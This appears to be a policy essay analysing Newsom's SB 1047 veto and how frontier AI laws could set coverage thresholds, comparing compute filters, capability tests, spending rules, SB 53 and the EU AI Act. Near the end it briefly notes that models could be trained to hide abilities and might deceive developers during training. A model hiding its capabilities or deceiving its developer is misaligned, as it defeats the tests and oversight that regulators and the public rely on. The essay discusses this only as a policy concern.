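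Newsom wrote that small models might become dangerous and that SB 1047 ignored them, but he didn't propose giving every small model the bill's audits and safety protocols. A law could cover a small model that helps people design toxins without covering one that translates menus. Conmy paraphrases Newsom as wanting to regulate "small models and companies", and Hammond claims he wanted a law on all models, but neither demand is in the veto message.

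Small models can also come from large companies. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Newsom said "smaller upstarts" could prove just as disruptive, but he was writing about models rather than companies. In his discussion with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball gave the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, which did extremely well on mathematics benchmarks but might be surprisingly small and far below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI could afford to test such a model, so a law could cover it without imposing duties on startups. Brundage was right that the bill used a model's size as a stand-in for the size of its developer, but a legislature can treat the two separately.

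Conmy's joke about Pelosi shows that Pelosi and Newsom had different ideas of what the veto was for. It doesn't show that Newsom contradicted himself, since he isn't responsible for how she read his message. Her fellow California Democrat Zoe Lofgren also praised him. The full title of the House Science Committee Democrats' press release, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), calls the bill "Over-Restrictive". Both congresswomen had opposed SB 1047 for months, so they welcomed its defeat even though one of Newsom's reasons pointed towards more regulation.

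Mowshowitz had a better argument about practice. Like Ball, he worried that rules on how AI is used would be burdensome. He thought they could ruin small entrepreneurs and academics, whereas SB 1047, he said, would not have affected them "in any way at all". That overstates the contrast, given the bill's possible effect on large open-weight models. But he was right that Newsom's message left a practical problem unsolved. Newsom wanted the state to take dangerous small models seriously and to protect innovation, but he did not explain how a law could cover those models without burdening the many harmless ones.

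### Sincerity and foresight

Many of the critics' posts are about Newsom's motives. Piper wrote that he was in the pocket of lobbyists, and Mowshowitz listed lobbying, concern for the industry and presidential ambitions as possible explanations. Newsom was certainly under pressure. The Los Angeles Times reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on lobbying over SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. The political scientist Thad Kousser offered KQED a more innocent explanation, that officials who lacked the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects may have thought a veto was safer. None of this determines whether the reasons in the veto message are good, because a politician can give a sound argument he doesn't care about or sincerely believe a bad one.

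Mowshowitz looked for anyone who thought Newsom meant what he wrote and found only Ball, who took at least some of the message as sincere. In Hyperdimensional, Ball took seriously Newsom's stated intention to regulate AI further and noted that California might become the country's main AI regulator. Ball did not claim that Newsom would have signed a more comprehensive SB 1047, though Mowshowitz first read him that way before correcting himself. Platformer's *Can AI regulation survive the First Amendment?* similarly predicted that Newsom would sign another version of the bill, perhaps as early as the next year. In September 2025, five days before he signed SB 53, Newsom told an audience in New York that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance". He did not say which bill he meant, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). Newsom's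 later conduct supports Ball's reading, but it does not show whether he objected to SB 1047 for missing small models.

Ashwinee Panda, an AI researcher, defended the substance of the small-model complaint, calling it "remarkably prescient" because he expected many dangerous abilities to appear in small models as more developers copied the leading labs' distillation methods. His forecast has held up fairly well, since cheaper general models have quickly caught up with older expensive ones, partly through distillation. This supports Newsom's premise that smaller models may become dangerous, but it doesn't resolve Rozenshtein's objection, because the case for extending the law to small models grows stronger as they become more dangerous.

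Ball made a similar point about OpenAI's o1 reasoning models. They scored highest on benchmarks when OpenAI released them in mid-September 2024, but did not appear to have used enough training compute for SB 1047 to cover them. Ball told Rozenshtein and colleagues that Newsom was "certainly right" that choosing a threshold is hard, but agreed that the message was confusing and had "a lot of contradictions in there". He himself welcomed the veto because he thought SB 1047 tried to do too much at once, with its rules on liability, data centers, auditors and whistleblowers. He proposed breaking it into smaller bills.

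## What kind of rule would answer both complaints?

To answer both of Newsom's complaints, a rule would have to cover a dangerous model that cost little to train and spare a large one that is harmless. Two invented models make it easier to compare the possible designs. The first is an open-weight model that a small company trained for $10 million. It matches the previous year's most capable model on cyber tasks, and that older model was good enough at hacking to need safeguards. At the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, about $1.70 for every 10^18 operations, $10 million buys

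(10^7 ÷ 1.70) × 10^18 ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 operations

or 6 percent of SB 1047's compute threshold. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, so the example is realistic. The second is the retailer's model, which cost over $100 million and answers questions about refunds. Suppose it could not help anyone cause a catastrophe.

### The California Report on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts possible thresholds into four kinds and compares each with an existing rule.

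| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Similar rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | number of employees | businesses with at most 10 employees need not keep certain injury logs |
| Cost | training compute | some plants need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of pollutants a year |
| The model | score at finding software vulnerabilities | children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
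| Impact | number of business users | online platforms with 45 million EU users face closer scrutiny |

They recommend starting with a quantity that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect startups might exempt companies with few employees, and one that wants to prevent misuse might look at test results. SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophes, so on this principle it should have measured what models can do.

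But the choice of quantity also depends on practical matters. Experts may disagree about how to measure a quantity, or outsiders may be unable to check it. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a test on it, but checking its training compute may mean monitoring the developer's chips. Timing is a particular problem, because the quantities that best indicate harm are the ones a developer learns last. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it has no test results until it has a model, and no figures on impact until people use it. A rule that applies only after people start using a model comes too late to govern how the developer chose its training data.

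Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on training compute alone. Models for different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, better algorithms soon make any threshold out of date, and the total does not show how widely people will use a model. Developers are also shifting computation from training to use, and distillation and AI-generated training data make the total harder to count. Like Heim and Koessler, they think compute works best as an easy first filter, if regulators use it at all. Their draft received over 60 comments. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds agreed that the thresholds have significant flaws, but some still called them necessary, while others wanted a stronger rejection.

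### A compute filter followed by tests

Under Heim and Koessler's recommended design, the heavier duties apply only to models that prove dangerous in testing. The retailer would test its model, find nothing dangerous, and be free of most of the burden, so Newsom's complaint about deployment would no longer apply to its clearest example.

The filter matters more for the small-model complaint, because the rule wouldn't require anyone to test a dangerous model that the filter missed. A harmless model that it caught could still be exempted after testing. With the filter at 10^26 operations, nobody would have to test the $10 million model. The filter would have to be below 5.9 × 10^24 to include it. Training a model with 10^24 operations would cost about $1.7 million at DeepSeek's price, so a filter set there would also cover many startups and some university groups.

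A low filter is affordable if crossing it triggers only a test. Take the earlier example of 100 models, where the original threshold covered 12 models, seven of them dangerous, and the lower one covered 30, nine of them dangerous. Full duties cost $5 million a year for each model. Suppose a test costs $500,000 and always gives the right answer. Testing all 30 models, then imposing full duties on the nine dangerous ones, costs

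30 × $0.5 million + 9 × $5 million = $60 million

which is what full duties for the original 12 would have cost. For the same money, the rule now covers two more dangerous models, and the harmless ones owe only a test.

A poor test would undo this. If it missed a third of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones, full duties would apply to about two harmless models and six dangerous ones, one fewer dangerous model than the original threshold covered without any testing. A legislature that doubts its tests could still impose some duties, such as protecting the weights, on every model above a second, higher threshold.

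### Thresholds on measured ability

A legislature could also do without the filter and regulate any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities. This rule would fit the purpose of SB 1047 best. It would cover the $10 million model because of its hacking ability and exempt the retailer's. Unlike a compute threshold, it could also cover a small biology model, if someone had designed a suitable test.

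Coverage under such a rule would still not depend on how a model is deployed. If the retailer's model were good at hacking, it would be covered even though the retailer used it only to discuss refunds. That is sensible for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted duties to depend on use.

The law would have to say exactly how to run the test. If the threshold were a score of 50 percent, a model that succeeds on 5 percent of its attempts at each problem would fall below it with one try per problem but above it with twenty, so the number of tries would decide whether the law applied. The tools and time the model gets could also decide this. Settings that are fair this year may be too strict or too generous once computation is cheaper.

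Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can write thresholds of this kind yet. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They write that a law on frontier AI should help to settle these questions, so it is unwise to make its coverage depend on the answers. This argument is good for deception, where researchers dispute what their experiments show, but weaker for hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute already measures. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a trigger for models with clearly dangerous abilities might be reasonable if legislators write it cautiously.

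### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this approach with finance, where a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory. Leading AI companies also change more slowly than their models, so the spending threshold would need fewer updates.

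A company-wide rule can deal with dangers that no single model presents. One developer might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from spies. Another might run hundreds of small models together, or combine a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. Developers also constantly fine-tune and recombine their models, and if a company reports at regular intervals on everything it has built, no one has to decide which changes create a new model.

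Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule answers part of the small-model complaint, because OpenAI would owe duties for its small models as well as its large ones. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered. Their rule would also cover the $10 million model if OpenAI or Google trained it.

In the example, however, a small company trained the model for 1 percent of the sum that triggers the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. A second company-based rule might work if only a few companies made such models, but they doubt that the number would stay small. Restricting who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure,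 partly by using the best frontier models.

The rule would cover the retailer only if it spent over $1 billion on AI research, but a law based on the size of the whole company might cover it regardless. Bommasani and colleagues warn that ordinary measures of company size can cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI, while missing small ones such as DeepSeek that build influential models. Some leading AI developers have few employees. A threshold based on AI spending leaves out the large firms that are only trying out AI, but it can still miss the small developers. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the group's draft, preferred thresholds that combine compute with other measures to thresholds based on the developer.

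### Several triggers, as in Europe

The EU's AI Act shows how a legislature can combine triggers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. But the European Commission can designate a model below that level too. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Commission can consider the number of parameters, the amount of data, the cost and energy of training, test results, and the model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can formally alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

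The $10 million model, at 5.9 × 10^24 operations, would be below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The panel could still raise an alert about its hacking scores, and the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk. The model would then lose the Act's exemption from some transparency duties, which covers open models only if they pose no systemic risk. The retailer's model would be above the threshold, but the retailer could argue that the model posed no systemic risk.

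Because the EU's threshold has no cost condition, it will gradually cover cheaper models. A $10 million run reaches 10^25 operations when the price falls from $1.70 to $1 for every 10^18. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, that takes

2.1 × log₂ 1.7 ≈ 1.6 years

SB 1047's fixed cost threshold would have had the opposite effect, letting more large models escape as prices fell.

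The Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if someone notices it. Counting users is hard for open-weight models because their developers often do not know who runs them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest getting the figures from the companies that host models, which can count downloads or requests. Even then, the Commission would often act after people already had copies of the weights.

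### What California enacted

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets two levels of duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. There is no minimum training cost. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from their internal use of frontier models.

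The law places no requirements on the $10 million model. It encourages frontier developers to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold, but the small company is not a frontier developer. The law also does not cover a specialized protein model, however much compute it uses, because the definition includes only models trained on broad data and designed for general tasks.

The result would be the same if the small company had spent its $10 million fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. The combined compute could make the new version a frontier model, but the company would be a frontier developer only if it had used more than 10^26 operations itself. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's lower thresholds for fine-tuning.

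The retailer would probably have the heavier duties, because the revenue test counts all its sales, not just its AI income. A new laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were far more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would reverse this. SB 53 would still burden the retailer less than SB 1047 would have, since it requires no outside audit and does not ban the release of risky models.

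An earlier version of the bill came closer to answering both complaints. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), under the July version a company became a "large developer" by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties then extended to its other general-purpose models. The company could exclude a model that posed no material catastrophic risk, as long as its published protocol explained how it decided. This version would therefore have covered a large company's cheap but dangerous model and let the company exclude its harmless ones, but it would still not have covered the small company's $10 million model.

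The Legislature narrowed this design in September. Among other changes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), it excluded all models below the compute threshold, even those of large developers, and removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Even with that power, the Attorney General could not extend coverage to poorer developers or ones well behind the frontier. If he found that they might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to send the Legislature a proposal.

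Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can check the result. These criteria are close to the practical tests in the California Report. The department accepted public comments until June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

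The committee expected that the department might recommend definitions based on what models can do. But the law requires the department to keep the definitions aimed at models and developers "at the frontier", which is a poor fit for a cheap model that matches last year's best. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, which might require another law.

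New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315 respectively. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both, along with California's law, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. When the California committee compared SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, it found that the RAISE Act had no process like SB 53's for reviewing the definitions. New York has since amended the act.

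### What each design costs

The table shows how each design treats the two models. The last column shows when a developer would learn that it had duties, which affects how easily it could prepare.

| Design | Small company's $10 million model | Retailer's harmless large model | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at 10^26, then tests | missed | spared after testing | before training, for the test |
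| Filter at 10^24, then tests | covered if the test works | spared after testing | before training, for the test |
| Measured ability alone | covered if someone tests it | spared | after training |
| AI research budget over $1 billion | missed | spared | when it plans the year's spending |
| SB 53 | missed | heavier duties | before training |
| EU AI Act | missed unless designated | covered unless it rebuts the presumption | before training, or on designation |

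A compute filter gives developers early notice, but the state has to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation that produced artificial training data, the wasted part of a run that failed and restarted, or the learning a future model does while people use it. Two states with the same threshold could count differently, so a model might be covered in one and not the other. A filter as low as 10^24 operations would also make the regulator deal with many more developers.

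Company-based rules are easier to administer, but they miss companies behind the frontier. Companies might also try to avoid the rules by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, as they already do when several banks are under common control. Combining triggers can close more gaps, but it makes coverage harder to predict. For example, a startup whose model is below the EU's compute threshold cannot be sure that the Commission won't apply the rules to it anyway.

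Every design that covers the $10 million model relies on tests that come after training. By then the developer has paid for the training, and a thief may have had months to steal an unfinished version. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. An open-weight model has to be tested before release. A rule with a compute filter can require that, but without the filter a regulator may not learn of the model until it appears online.

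Developers can also game tests. They can train a model to hide an ability or, more simply, not look for it. If a bad result brings heavy duties, a company has a reason to test less and to publish less of what it finds. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these dangers. A filter that makes testing compulsory reduces the problem, but the developer could still run a weak test. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI rules in New York as a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

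An outside tester would help, if it were competent and independent. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed yearly audits for SB 53, starting in 2030 to give a young industry time to grow, but the Legislature dropped them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom has since signed a law on independent organizations that assess AI models and another creating a register of AI auditors. In November 2026, experts he had convened recommended independent testing at every stage, including training, under standards that "all AI companies must follow". Testing during training would reduce the delay. Taken literally, "all AI companies" would also include the company with the $10 million model.

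A rule based on what a model can do would require testing, and someone would have to pay for it. A $500,000 test would add 0.5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 5 percent to the cost of a $10 million one. The state could pay for the tests to spare small developers the expense, but it would then have to hire people who can find what a model is capable of before attackers do.
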